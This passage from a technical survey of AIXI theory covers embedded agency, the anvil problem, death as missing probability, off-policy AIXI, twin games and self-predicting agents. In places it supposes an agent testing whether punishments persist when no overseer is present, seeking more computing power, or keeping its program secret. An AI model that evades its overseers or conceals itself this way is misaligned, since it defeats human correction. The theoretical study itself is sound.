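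This short-sighted agent must eventually stop behaving erratically. This follows from dominance and is not a published result. As in matching pennies, each mistake uses up weight, because whenever the agent turns the lamp off, the missing reward falsifies programs whose combined weight is at least half the control model's. If the control model takes 400 bits in total, this can happen at most $2^{401}$ times, or about $5 \times 10^{120}$. An agent that looks further ahead lacks even this guarantee, because something like a dogmatic prior could keep it in a pointless routine forever.

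Wyeth accepts that Christiano's argument is stronger when something in the world can corrupt the agent's actions, a case he explores with a variant called off-policy AIXI. He says it is also stronger for agents that have to predict their own actions, such as joint AIXI, because their actions are no longer free.

### An agent made of bits

Another approach is to remove the boundary altogether. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, do this in two stages.

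They begin by placing the agent's code and memory in the environment, while a separate machine with unlimited computing power still runs the code. At each step the agent proposes its next code, and the environment returns the code the agent will actually use, which may be different. Actions and percepts no longer need their own channels, because the agent and the environment can write them into this shared memory.

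The environment can now respond to the agent's code as well as its behaviour. For every agent, some environment always gives that agent a reward of 0 and all others a reward of 1. Orseau and Ring conclude that no agent can match every other agent in all environments, even in the long run.

They then let the environment do the computing too. The agent is now just a string of bits in the environment, like one tape of a larger Turing machine, and the best agent is

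$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t}) \big[\, \gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t}) \,\big].$$

The initial program $\pi_1$ has at most $\tilde l$ bits, and $\pi_t$ is what the agent's part of the world contains at step $t$. The probabilities $\rho$ describe how the world changes $\pi_t$, $u$ measures how good the result is, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight given to step $t$.

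AIXI's formula has a maximum at every step, but this one has a single maximum, over the initial program $\pi_1$. Everything after that follows from the laws of the environment. Orseau and Ring write that only the programmers who choose $\pi_1$ make a genuine choice, and that the programmers are also part of the environment.

One of Orseau and Ring's examples is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to local rules. With $\tilde l = 100$, the agent would start as a 10 × 10 square of cells. Some of the cells form a pattern that they call its heart, and the utility is 1 as long as the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders may enter from outside and destroy it. The best starting square is the one whose heart survives longest on average, and the agent might need to detect and avoid gliders to achieve this. The agent may move away from its original cells, and the boundary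 between it and its surroundings may become unclear or disappear.

In this framework, by definition, a machine in the world computes the agent's actions. The agent may not know this, because $\rho$ represents the designers' beliefs about the world, and the agent's initial program need not contain them. Soares objects that the definition does little to explain naturalized induction, since we must supply $\rho$ in advance.

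Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, consider the framework a better fit for the real world than the traditional one, but they find that a new difficulty arises when an agent reasons about its future versions as ordinary parts of the environment. In their formal-logic model, one naive way of doing this lets the agent put off an important task forever.

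Wyeth and Hutter think the framework seems to capture all the problems of being part of the world, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. AIXI's formula specifies how to learn and plan, whereas Orseau and Ring's formula picks the best of $2^{100}$ starting squares, and any method of learning or planning would have to be found inside the chosen square.

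## Does AIXI's missing self-model make it act badly?

AIXI has no hypothesis in which a machine in its world computes its actions, and critics have predicted that this would cause specific mistakes. Fox's *Anvil Problem* quotes a 2008 comment in which Yudkowsky wrote that AIXI and AIXItl would eventually "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". He argued that neither agent can conceive of an outside event changing how it computes. Other critics expect AIXI to lose to opponents who can read its program, to betray an identical twin, and to see no value in a faster processor.

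Such mistakes could come from AIXI's incomputability, its Cartesian boundary, or the risks that every agent runs when it learns by trial and error.

### The anvil

Bensinger defends the prediction in *The Problem with AIXI*, which he wrote as a dialogue with Xia, a fictional supporter of AIXI. He argues that AIXI can't expect to die, though he doesn't claim to know what it would expect after the blow instead. If it has always been in a laboratory, it will probably expect to keep seeing the laboratory. If it has learned about its camera, it may expect a clearer view once the lens is out of the way.

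Xia suggests adding programs that halt, or that print a special DEATH symbol and nothing else afterwards. Bensinger replies that such programs would have too little weight. For any program that reproduces the history so far and then prints DEATH forever, a shorter one reproduces the same history and continues as before. Xia points out that after 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, an endless run of zeros is a natural guess. Bensinger agrees, but thinks AIXI's history before the anvil would show no such pattern. Its punishments have always ended, so a program in which they never end needs extra code.

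The anonymous AIXI researcher whose comments Bensinger published sees no real difference between receiving no more percepts and receiving a black screen with the lowest reward forever. A program can output those percepts, so AIXI already considers that future. AIXI may not know that dropping an anvil on itself leads to that future until it has dropped one, but the researcher says this is true of any learner, including humans.

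Both arguments can be right, because a hypothesis can be in the class and still have too little weight to matter. Suppose that a program in which the anvil ends all reward is 30 bits longer than one in which life goes on. It then has about a billionth of the weight. If nothing speaks in favour of dropping the anvil, this is enough to stop AIXI, which compares exact values. But suppose that another program, in which the anvil brings a similarly large gain, is only 20 bits longer than the ordinary one. It outweighs the fatal program by a factor of about a thousand, and AIXI drops the anvil. (These lengths are invented, and the real ones depend on the universal machine.)

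Xia also proposes training: the programmers could lower AIXI's reward whenever it starts to lift the anvil. Bensinger has three objections:

- AIXI would learn what its programmers think is deadly, and they may overlook some dangers.
- A brief punishment wouldn't outweigh a hypothesis that a fortune lies at the bottom of a cliff.
- AIXI would notice that the punishments come from a hand on a button, and might test whether the cliff still hurts when nobody is there to press it.

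The anonymous researcher is more hopeful, because adults can teach children about dangers the children have never experienced, and AIXI explores only when it expects exploring to increase its reward. But the researcher admits that keeping control this way could be very hard over long periods.

Bensinger thinks that people can learn from others' deaths in a way AIXI can't. No living person has died, but we see others die and conclude that we could too. AIXI could watch an anvil crush an identical machine without concluding anything about itself. One forum commenter suggested connecting several AIXItls so that each also receives the others' percepts. If an anvil fell on one, the rest would receive garbage from it. The shortest program for all these percepts might apply the same rule to every machine, including the one receiving them. AIXI's definition allows this, since one rule for all the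 machines can be shorter than a rule with an exception, but nobody has proved that it would happen.

The same arguments apply to AIXItl, which is computable, so incomputability isn't the cause. Any agent that learns by trial and error risks making a fatal mistake on its first try. The boundary between agent and environment makes that mistake harder to avoid, because it removes the most direct way of learning from another agent's death.

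### Death as missing probability

Xia's programs that halt are already in AIXI's class, because Hutter's definition allows a program to stop printing. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the probability that goes missing in this way as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. If $h$ is the history before step $t$, the chance of death after action $a_t$ in environment $\nu$ is

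$$L_\nu(h a_t) = 1 - \sum_{e_t} \nu(e_t \mid h a_t).$$

The agent is a rule that turns histories into actions. It can act only after it receives a percept, so it never acts again if the next percept doesn't come.

Martin and colleagues prove that, for a reward-maximising agent, this kind of death is equivalent to entering a state with a reward of 0 forever. They use the recursive definition of value, which counts every reward as it arrives. Whether 0 is good or bad depends on the other rewards available.

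Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example that makes this easy to calculate. Action 1 is safe and pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that the environment ends before paying. A reward at step $t$ counts for $2^{-t}$ of its face value. The two simplest plans have the values

$$\text{always 1:}\;\; \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots = 1, \qquad \text{always 2:}\;\; 2\left(\tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \tfrac1{64} + \dots\right) = \tfrac23 ,$$

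so an agent that knows this environment plays safe.

Subtracting 3 from every reward changes the reward for action 1 to −2 and for action 2 to −1. In an environment that never ends, this would lower the value of every plan by 3 and change no decision. Here the value of the safe plan falls to −2, but the value of the risky plan falls only to −1/3, because the agent receives no more negative rewards after it dies. The agent now chooses action 2.

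Martin and colleagues prove two theorems about when an agent that knows its environment chooses death. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death, as long as another action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. With rewards between −1 and 0, it therefore seeks death unless it can stay alive without receiving any negative reward. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard, so that an agent destroys itself once it becomes capable of doing so, but they acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous.

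AIXI has to estimate the risk of death from experience, which contains only steps that it survived. Suppose environment $\mu$ carries a 10% risk of death at every step. Let $\mu'$ be the same environment without the risk, with its probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. $\mu$ assigns each percept 0.9 times the probability that $\mu'$ does, so each step the agent survives multiplies the weight of $\mu$ relative to $\mu'$ by 0.9. After 100 steps, this factor is about 0.000027. Even if $\mu$ started with 1,000 times the weight of $\mu'$, it would now have less than a thirtieth of the weight of $\mu'$.

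Only the agent's death could favour the true environment $\mu$ over $\mu'$, the same environment without the risk of death, and the agent can't learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that if AIXI survives forever in a computable environment, its estimate of the risk from the actions it takes goes to zero, whatever the true risk is. The proof applies Solomonoff's convergence theorem to $\mu'$ instead of $\mu$. With a constant 10% risk of death at each step, the chance of surviving forever is zero, but any agent that has survived a long time will underestimate the risk.

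AIXI's estimate of the chance that an untried action would kill it can stay high. Suppose that staying on a cliff gives a reward of 0.6 at every step, and that AIXI has two equally weighted hypotheses about jumping. In one, the jump is fatal, and in the other, it leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever. If 1 is the value of getting the maximum reward forever, jumping is worth 0.5 and staying 0.6, so AIXI stays. Both hypotheses predict the same percepts for an agent that stays, so AIXI's estimate of the chance that jumping would kill it remains 50%. Martin and colleagues use a similar cliff to show that AIXI "learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". If the fatal hypothesis had only a third of the weight, AIXI would jump.

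AIXI can therefore represent death as the end of its percepts or a permanent drop in its rewards to zero, but not as the destruction of the machine that computes its actions. It can expect that nothing will follow a jump, but not by reasoning that the jump would smash its own processor.

The missing probability may also have little to do with real danger. A program can stop printing because it is stuck in an endless search, and Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability usually reflects a chance of death. They propose treating it as ignorance, where the hypothesis makes no prediction about what comes next. A cautious agent can then assume the worst possible percepts. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst case is a reward of 0 forever, which gives the same values as before.

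In the example with rewards of 1 and 2, however, the worst reward is 1. Counting each missing step as 1 adds 2/3 to the value of always choosing action 2, raising it to 4/3, so the cautious agent takes the risk. Subtracting 3 from every reward now lowers the value of both plans by 3 and doesn't change the choice. The theorem about suicidal agents therefore depends on interpreting the missing probability as death.

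### Learning from interference

According to Wyeth, Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not drop an anvil on itself, since people believed in immaterial souls for most of history and mostly did fine. The two eventually traced their disagreement to a detail in AIXI's definition, which is what it should do after a history that contains actions it would not have chosen. This could happen if an electrode in its hardware changed its actions.

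The standard extension of AIXI takes the recorded actions as given and plans the best way to continue. Wyeth compares this to watching a foolish friend play a video game and then taking over the controller. The friend's bad moves are not evidence about the rules of the game. Likewise, actions caused by an electrode give AIXI no evidence that the world can interfere with its choices.

Wyeth's alternative, off-policy AIXI, ignores the recorded actions. It works out from the percepts alone what AIXI would have done at each step,

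$$a^*_t = \pi\big(a^*_1 e_1 \ldots a^*_{t-1} e_{t-1}\big),$$

where $\pi$ is AIXI's policy with a fixed rule for breaking ties. It then plans as if it had taken these actions and received the real percepts in return. At step $t$ this takes about $t$ times as long as the standard calculation, but ε-optimal versions are still limit computable.

For example, suppose that action 1 pays 1 and action 0 pays nothing. A lamp lights up whenever an electrode is about to swap the two actions. If the agent chooses 1 while the lamp is on, the electrode changes the action to 0 and the agent gets no reward. Ordinary AIXI records that action 0 paid nothing, as expected, so it keeps choosing 1 and getting nothing when the lamp is on. Off-policy AIXI records that action 1 paid nothing while the lamp was on, so it can learn to choose 0 whenever the lamp lights up.

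Wyeth proves that this works for any computable interference. Let $f$ be the rule by which the world changes the agent's actions, and let $\mu_f$ be an environment that receives the intended actions, changes them according to $f$, and then responds as $\mu$ would. Then

$$V_\mu(\pi_{\text{off}} \text{ with interference } f) = V_{\mu_f}(\pi).$$

Off-policy AIXI does as well under interference as ordinary AIXI would in $\mu_f$, where nothing interferes. If $\mu$ and $f$ are computable, $\mu_f$ is in AIXI's class of environments.

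To deal with the anvil, Wyeth imagines engineers who teach the agent about the outside world and tamper harmlessly with its hardware before they give it powerful tools. The same laws of physics explain the world and the tampering, so a short program can predict both. The agent could then infer that a crushed processor would mean permanent interference, and possibly a reward of 0 forever. It would avoid the anvil without believing that the processor chooses its actions.

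The theorem covers only interference with actions. The agent must still remember its percepts correctly and recompute its past choices without error, so the theorem doesn't cover a magnet that erases its memory. Wyeth also assumes that someone has built a very good approximation of AIXI. His final step, from harmless tampering to a fatal blow, relies on an informal argument about simplicity, and an untested hypothesis about a fortune under the anvil could still undermine it.

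In the discussion that followed, some commenters doubted the comparison with humans, since pain protects people whatever they believe about souls. One noted that people who can't feel pain injure themselves, sometimes fatally. Wyeth agreed that it seems wise to include something like pain in the rewards, and that engineers would have to protect the agent while it learns. He also conceded that off-policy AIXI can learn about its hardware only through how the hardware affects its performance, and that it might never conclude from merely seeing computers that it is part of the universe.

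Ordinary AIXI fails to learn from the electrode because of how the standard extension records actions at the Cartesian boundary. Off-policy AIXI corrects this, but it still has to learn by trial and error.

### When others can read the program

Soares designed a game that AIXItl can't win however long it practises. It takes place in Botworld, a simulated grid world in which each robot contains a computer. One robot carries cargo worth $1, and another, called Omega, carries cargo worth $100. Omega will swap only if it can check in advance that the first robot will keep its side of the bargain.

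Omega can't simulate a huge program, so it checks whether the first eight registers of the robot's memory contain a simple program that will drop the cargo on the next turn and then wait. To win, the robot has to replace its own program for one turn and restore it afterwards. Soares wrote a short program that does this. AIXItl can't, because it controls only its output register, and none of its actions change the registers that Omega checks.

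Soares's second game is a version of Heating Up in which another player, Omega, can detect the robot's heat. The robot and Omega each receive 2 if both cooperate. The robot can get 3 by exploiting Omega, but only after a long calculation that heats it up. A cautious Omega defects whenever the robot heats up, and both then receive 1. AIXItl runs all its candidate programs at every step, so it is always hot and gets 1.

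AIXItl is computable, so incomputability can't be the cause of these failures, and no amount of practice would prevent them. They come from the boundary between agent and environment, because Omega responds to something about the agent other than its actions.

One remedy is to let AIXItl's output rewrite its program. Soares objects that after the first step the machine might no longer be AIXItl, so the theorems about AIXItl might not apply to it. Another commenter proposed keeping AIXItl in a protected part of the memory. Each of its actions would be a complete program for the rest of the robot, and AIXItl would reload when that program finished. It could then learn to write the program Omega wants to see. This would work in Soares's game, because Omega inspects only eight registers, but an Omega that inspected the protected part would still refuse to trade.

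Wyeth replies that AIXI is incomputable, so it has no program for anyone to read. The problem can arise only for approximations of AIXI, and whether it does depends on how they work. He also thinks such situations almost never occur in practice and that people would do no better in them. If a doctor agreed to treat a patient only after seeing a particular pattern in a brain scan, most patients couldn't produce it. At best, they could direct their attention to certain kinds of thoughts.

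He concedes that an agent needs some access to its own thoughts to succeed at most tasks of this kind, which AIXI's definition does not provide. He suggests a setup similar to the protected memory, in which an inner approximation of AIXI chooses which computations an outer workspace runs and receives the results as percepts.

### Playing against a twin

In a mailing-list discussion in 2003, Yudkowsky argued that AIXI's inability to reflect on itself would hurt it in situations like the prisoner's dilemma. The clearest case is a game against an identical copy. If both players cooperate, each receives 2, and if both defect, each receives 1. If only one defects, that player receives 3 and the other 0. Two identical deterministic agents with identical histories always make the same move, so neither can receive 3 or 0. They would do best to cooperate, but Yudkowsky worried that AIXI wouldn't recognise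 the symmetry and would defect.

Whether AIXI defects against its twin depends on how it weights its hypotheses. (This analysis is derived from AIXI's definition and is not a published result.) A percept may depend on the action just before it, so AIXI's hypotheses can include an environment in which the other player always does what AIXI does. There, cooperating gives a reward of 2 and defecting gives 1. In a second environment, the other player always defects, so cooperating gives 0 and defecting gives 1. If the twins have always defected, both environments fit the history. An agent that looks one step ahead follows whichever has more weight. If that is the second environment, the twins defect forever.

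A patient agent has a reason to experiment. Suppose it assigns 1% probability to the copying environment and 99% to the rival, with 100 rounds to go. If copying is right, switching to cooperation gains 1 in each round, or 100 in total. If the rival is right, a single test loses 1. The expected gain is 1 and the expected loss is 0.99, so the agent cooperates. Its twin makes the same calculation and cooperates in the same round. Both receive 2, which falsifies the rival, and they continue to cooperate. AIXI's full class contains many other rivals, such as players who cooperate only in that round, so this outcome is not guaranteed for AIXI.

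The copying environment differs from the true one, which contains another AIXI and may lie outside the class. It wrongly predicts what would happen if one twin alone changed its move. But as long as the twins receive the same percepts, they always make the same moves, so the copying environment predicts every reward correctly.

The twins can't learn from experience if they play only once. If AIXI's leading hypotheses treat the other player's move as independent of its own, AIXI defects, because defecting gives a reward 1 higher whatever the other player does. This results from the boundary between AIXI and its environment, since AIXI varies its own action while holding the rest of the world fixed. Adding the true environment to the hypothesis class would not change the choice.

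Decision theorists disagree about whether defecting is a mistake. Causal decision theory, which counts only the effects of an action, recommends defecting because it won't change the twin's move. Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky prefers, an agent should choose as if it were deciding for everything that runs the same algorithm, so the twins should cooperate.

Wyeth accepts that causal agents do worse in some worlds where others know their program, but he thinks such worlds are rarer than critics suggest. An opponent will usually have to simulate the agent to predict it. The agent then can't tell whether it is the original or the simulation, and he tentatively suggests that this uncertainty would make a causal agent act as functional decision theory recommends. His reply works for an opponent who runs a simulation before moving, but not for a twin who moves at the same time.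 He adds that a superintelligent causal agent could keep its program secret or build a successor with a better decision theory.

### A faster processor

Fox argues that a future AI would need to understand itself because it may want to improve its own implementation or build a successor, and it would have to preserve its goals when it did. It may also have to refine goals that its designers didn't fully understand. AIXI can't benefit from a faster processor, because its definition already assumes that it can compute everything it needs. Soares accepts that AIXI may therefore safely assume that it will go on being AIXI, but he thinks this makes it a poor model for studying agents that change themselves.

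The difficulty appears when a limited machine approximates AIXI's formula. Suppose that it plays chess and can buy a faster processor for one unit of reward. The new processor would find better moves, but the opponent would answer any given sequence of moves exactly as before. An environment specifies only how percepts depend on actions, so it can't represent an improvement that lies entirely in the choice of actions. The machine's plan also assumes that it will choose the best moves later on, by its own estimates. It can therefore see the price of the processor but not the benefit. (This is also derived from the definition.)

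Programmers could reward the machine for upgrading itself. Bensinger objects that it would learn to make whatever movements earn the reward, without understanding that an upgrade changes its future actions.

An off-policy version might come closer to understanding this. With more computing power, it could recalculate its earlier choices and find that it had played badly. It might then treat the bad moves as interference and conclude that more computing power reduces interference. Wyeth raised this possibility but hasn't been able to prove it, because the approximations may not improve steadily. Another commenter suggested that an agent with an approximate model of itself could predict the effects of losing computing power much more easily than the effects of gaining it. Wyeth said it was an open question whether his version would seek more power.

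He concedes that the original AIXI doesn't cover self-improvement. Wyeth and Hutter find a similar limit in a version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle. That version also has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would treat an improvement to itself. The boundary prevents a limited machine from seeing the benefit of an upgrade, whereas these ideal agents don't need one. Wyeth would welcome a proof that direct approximations of AIXI can't improve themselves, because he wants to delay the arrival of AI that can.

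## What happens when an AIXI-like agent also predicts its own actions?

Many of the mistakes that critics expect from AIXI arise because it takes its own actions as inputs and never predicts them. An obvious remedy is to have it predict its actions along with its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the most direct version of this agent joint AIXI. Others had usually assumed that it fails, but Wyeth found no solid formal proof that AIXI can't work as part of its own world, so he and Hutter looked for one, with mixed results.

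### One mixture for actions and percepts

Joint AIXI treats its history as a single sequence, $a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \dots$, and predicts all of it with $M$, the universal mixture for plain sequences. Each hypothesis now has to account for the actions as well as the percepts. To evaluate a candidate action $a_t$, the agent appends it to the history $h$ and works out what $M$ predicts next:

$$M(e_t \mid h a_t) = \sum_\nu w_\nu(h a_t)\, \nu(e_t \mid h a_t), \qquad w_\nu(h a_t) = w_\nu\, \frac{\nu(h a_t)}{M(h a_t)} .$$

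It then plans as AIXI does, but with these probabilities in place of ξ's. The weight of each hypothesis now depends on the candidate action. A hypothesis that gave $a_t$ a high probability counts for more when the agent evaluates $a_t$, so the agent's own choice becomes evidence about its environment.

This can help in the single game against a twin, where a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Suppose there are two equally weighted hypotheses, one in which both twins cooperate and get 2 each, and one in which both defect and get 1 each. AIXI ignores what the hypotheses predict about its own move, so it values cooperating at (2 + 0)/2 = 1 and defecting at (3 + 1)/2 = 2, and it defects. Joint AIXI discards the second hypothesis when it considers cooperating and the first when it considers defecting, so it values cooperating at 2 and defecting at 1, and it cooperates.

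The same reasoning can also lead an agent to waste money. Suppose a machine pays 1 on good days and nothing on bad days, whatever the agent does, and pressing a green button costs 0.2. The agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses. In the first, the day is good and the agent presses the button with probability 90%. In the second, the day is bad and the agent presses it with probability 10%. Joint AIXI assigns a good day a probability of 90% if it presses the button and 10% if it doesn't, so it values pressing at 0.7 and not pressing at 0.1. AIXI assigns a good day a probability of 50% either way, so it values pressing at 0.3 and not pressing at 0.5, and doesn't press.

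Wyeth and Hutter describe joint AIXI as following a kind of evidential decision theory, which judges an action partly by what it would be evidence for. They also call its planning somewhat short-sighted because, when it predicts the next percept, it considers the action it is about to choose but not the later actions it intends to take.

An agent can predict whole histories without treating its actions as evidence. Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, also uses a universal mixture over programs that generate both actions and observations, but updates the mixture's weights only on the world's responses. Under this rule, the agent learns nothing about the day from pressing the green button. Wyeth and Hutter mention a mixture that follows a similar rule and prove that it dominates both ξ and joint AIXI's predictions. It dominates ξ because combining ξ with a policy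 that tosses coins gives one of the hypotheses in $M$, and that hypothesis predicts percepts exactly as ξ does.

### The simplest environment

Solomonoff's convergence theorem doesn't cover joint AIXI's history. The agent chooses its actions by maximising over $M$'s forecasts, so the process that generates the history is outside the hypothesis class. Wyeth and Hutter found no useful guarantee about the actions, so they consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

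Their example is an environment with two actions, 0 and 1, where the reward always equals the action. AIXI's mixture learns this easily. A copying program that takes the actions as input has some weight $w$, so by dominance ξ never gives the observed rewards a total probability below $w$. For joint AIXI's mixture, they prove that there is a sequence of actions for which

$$\prod_{t=1}^{n} M(e_t = a_t \mid h_{<t}\, a_t) \;\to\; 0, \qquad \text{although} \qquad \xi(a_{1:n} \,\|\, a_{1:n}) \;\geq\; w .$$

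(The sequence $a_{1:n}$ appears on both sides of the bar because the rewards equal the actions.) Joint AIXI's predictions therefore don't dominate ξ. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that ξ doesn't dominate joint AIXI's predictions either.

The agent is no longer guaranteed to learn the copying rule, because any hypothesis that contains the rule must now also predict the actions. Suppose the shortest copying hypothesis is 10 bits long and treats the actions as coin tosses. By the 100th action, it contributes only $2^{-110}$ to $M$'s probability for the history. A 60-bit program that prints the same 100 actions and the first 99 rewards, and then nothing more, contributes $2^{-60}$. This program doesn't predict the next reward, but it outweighs the copying hypothesis by a factor of $2^{50}$ because it predicted the actions better. The next reward rules it out, but if the actions follow a suitable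 incomputable pattern, similar programs keep taking its place.

### How a hard half spoils an easy half

Both this result and a more encouraging one come from *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011), which was motivated by classification. If a sequence alternates between images of letters and their labels, a simple rule may generate each label from its image even though no computable distribution generates the images. Hutter had asked whether Solomonoff induction would learn such a rule, and the question had been open for six years.

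The counterexample starts with a string $z$ such that $M$ assigns almost no probability to $z0$ or $z1$. To build $z$, we choose a small threshold such as $2^{-1000}$, start with the empty string, and approximate $M(z0)$ and $M(z1)$ from below. Whenever one of them passes the threshold, we add the *other* bit to $z$. Each addition leaves behind a branch with probability above $2^{-1000}$, so this happens fewer than $2^{1000}$ times. After the last addition, $M(z0)$ and $M(z1)$ together are at most $2^{-999}$.

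But a short program prints $z$, because it only has to follow this recipe. The instructions might take 200 bits, and the number 1,000 takes about 20. $M(z)$ is then at least $2^{-220}$, so the chance that any bit follows $z$ is at most $2^{-779}$. The program never detects that $z$ is complete, so it keeps checking whether another probability has passed the threshold and prints nothing more.

Lattimore and colleagues join such strings into an infinite sequence, using increasingly strict thresholds so that the earlier strings don't matter. They then write every bit twice, so each even bit copies the one before it. A program that gets stuck after some bit of the original sequence can be modified to print every bit twice, but to delay each second copy until it has computed the next original bit. The modified program gets stuck between the two copies of that bit. Since the modification adds only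 a fixed number of bits to the program, programs like this keep a fixed share of the weight. Infinitely often, $M$ therefore gives at least some fixed probability to the sequence ending just before a bit that is predictable from the previous one.

For joint AIXI, the first copy of each bit is an action and the second is a reward. The possibility of no reward at all keeps the right reward's probability down. The wrong reward's probability falls to zero, which follows from the proof of the positive theorem below. The right reward always keeps at least some fixed probability $c$, because another modification of the programs prints the second copy immediately. If we read missing probability as a risk of death, as Martin and colleagues do, joint AIXI would keep overestimating its chance of dying before the next reward.

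### What rescaling repairs

Solomonoff's normalisation removes the missing probability by dividing each forecast by the total for all possible next symbols:

$$\hat M(b \mid x) = \frac{M(b \mid x)}{M(0 \mid x) + M(1 \mid x)} .$$

If $M$ assigns probability 0.2 to the right bit, 0.001 to the wrong bit and the remaining 0.799 to no further bit appearing, the rescaled probability of the right bit is about 0.995. Lattimore and colleagues prove that the rescaled mixture $\hat M$ learns any computable pattern within a sequence, however disordered the rest is. More precisely, if a program reads the sequence so far, either predicts the next bit or abstains, and makes infinitely many predictions that are all right, then $\hat M$'s probability for the right bit at the predicted positions approaches 1.

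The proof compares programs that break the pattern with programs that mark the end of their output. Stopping any program as soon as it breaks the pattern turns it into a program for a finite string with a marked end. Changing the last bit of that string adds only a constant number of bits to the program. The total weight of the programs that first break the pattern at bit $n$ is therefore at most a constant times the total weight of those that print the correct first $n$ bits and mark the end there.

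Programs that mark the end of a sequence have to specify where it is. For an endless run of zeros, a short program can print zeros forever and keep its weight, while a program that stops after exactly 1,000,003 zeros has to contain that number. Lattimore and colleagues cite a theorem by Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky, unpublished at the time, that for every infinite sequence, the share of weight on programs that mark the end at bit $n$ goes to zero as $n$ grows. The share on programs that break the pattern also goes to zero.

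Wyeth and Hutter apply the theorem to joint AIXI. If the environment is deterministic, belongs to AIXI's class and never stops producing percepts, the probability that the rescaled mixture assigns to the actual next percept approaches 1, even if an adversary chooses the actions. These forecasts are limit computable with or without rescaling.

The result gives no speed of convergence and applies only to the percepts that follow actions the agent actually takes. Nobody has extended it to environments that involve chance, and Wyeth and Hutter think such an extension is unlikely to work.

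### Would joint AIXI choose the harmful actions?

Nobody has shown that joint AIXI's predictions would fail. The negative theorem assumes that an adversary chooses the actions, but joint AIXI chooses its own, and Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments. An incomputable policy can still produce a computable history. If joint AIXI settles into a simple routine in a computable deterministic environment, the whole history is computable and Solomonoff's theorem applies to all of it.

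In the copying environment, a joint AIXI that looks one step ahead must eventually choose action 1 forever, even without rescaling, and $M$ then learns the copying rule. (The argument combines facts from the proofs by Lattimore and colleagues and is not a published result.) Suppose the agent chose action 0 infinitely often. A reward of 1 would be the wrong percept at those steps, so its probability after action 0 would fall towards zero. After action 1, a reward of 1 would be the right percept, and $M$ always gives this at least the fixed probability $c$. From some step on, action 1 would therefore have the higher expected reward whenever the agent chose action 0, which is a contradiction. This argument doesn't extend directly to agents that plan further ahead or to more complicated environments.

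### Self-AIXI

Another approach keeps the environment and the agent's policy apart and learns about each separately. Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, call their agent Self-AIXI. Alongside its mixture over environments, it has a mixture $\zeta$ over policies:

$$\zeta(a_t \mid h) = \sum_{\pi} \omega_\pi(h)\, \pi(a_t \mid h).$$

The weights $\omega_\pi$ start from a prior and change by Bayes' rule each time the agent acts. Policies that predicted its action gain weight, and the others lose it. To choose an action, Self-AIXI computes

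$$Q(h, a) = \sum_{\pi} \omega_\pi(h) \sum_{\nu} w_\nu(h)\, Q^\pi_\nu(h, a)$$

for each action $a$ and takes the one with the highest value. Here $Q^\pi_\nu(h,a)$ is the expected discounted reward in environment $\nu$ if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows policy $\pi$ from then on. Unlike AIXI, Self-AIXI maximises only over the current action and predicts the later ones.

By its own estimate, the agent always chooses an action at least as good as what $\zeta$ predicted it would do. That choice becomes part of the history, so $\zeta$ learns to predict the better behaviour, and the next choice can improve on that. Catt and colleagues compare this to game-playing systems such as MuZero, which train a network to predict the good moves found by a search. In their experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in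 two others.

Self-AIXI's actions are evidence about its policy but not about its environment, because its prior treats the two as independent. Wyeth and Hutter note that this independence makes Self-AIXI less general than joint AIXI. Given the two hypotheses about the twin in the single game above, Self-AIXI would defect, as AIXI does.

The main theorem says that Self-AIXI's value approaches AIXI's. For every environment $\mu$ in the class,

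$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_S}_\mu \big[\, V^*_\xi(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi_S}_\xi(h_{<t}) \,\big] \to 0,$$

where $\pi_S$ is Self-AIXI's policy, $V_\xi$ is expected future reward under ξ, and the star denotes the best possible policy, which is AIXI's. The two agents may still choose different actions. A further theorem replaces ξ with the true environment in the comparison, provided that ξ also learns to predict what would happen if AIXI took over.

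These results assume that $\pi_S$ is one of the policies in the agent's own mixture, which is the grain of truth condition applied to the agent itself. If the agent considers all of AIXI's environments, Self-AIXI is incomputable too, so a class of computable policies doesn't contain $\pi_S$. Catt and colleagues point out that we can always add ξ to a class of environments. This works because mixing ξ with itself leaves it unchanged. They suggest the same step for policies, but adding $\pi_S$ changes the agent's forecasts of itself and so may change $\pi_S$. They leave the choice of policy class to future work, and Wyeth and Hutter point to reflective oracles as a way to meet the condition.

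Self-AIXI can get stuck even when its own policy is in the class. This can happen in a repeated version of the earlier choice between a reward of 0.6 and a door with two buttons behind it. This version is derived from the definition and is not a published result. The agent gets 0.6 for every step it stays in a corridor, while going through the door gives no reward for one step and leads permanently to the room with the buttons. The agent knows which button is which, and its mixture contains two equally weighted policies. Both stay in the corridor, but in the room one would always press the good button and the other the bad one.

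Each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, and values are scaled so that a constant reward of 1 has value 1. AIXI then values going through the door at 0.9. Self-AIXI values it at only 0.45, because it gives itself an even chance of pressing the bad button forever, so it stays in the corridor, which has value 0.6. If it entered the room, it would press the good button. Its true policy is therefore the first of the two it considers, but it can't learn this in the corridor, where both policies predict the same actions.

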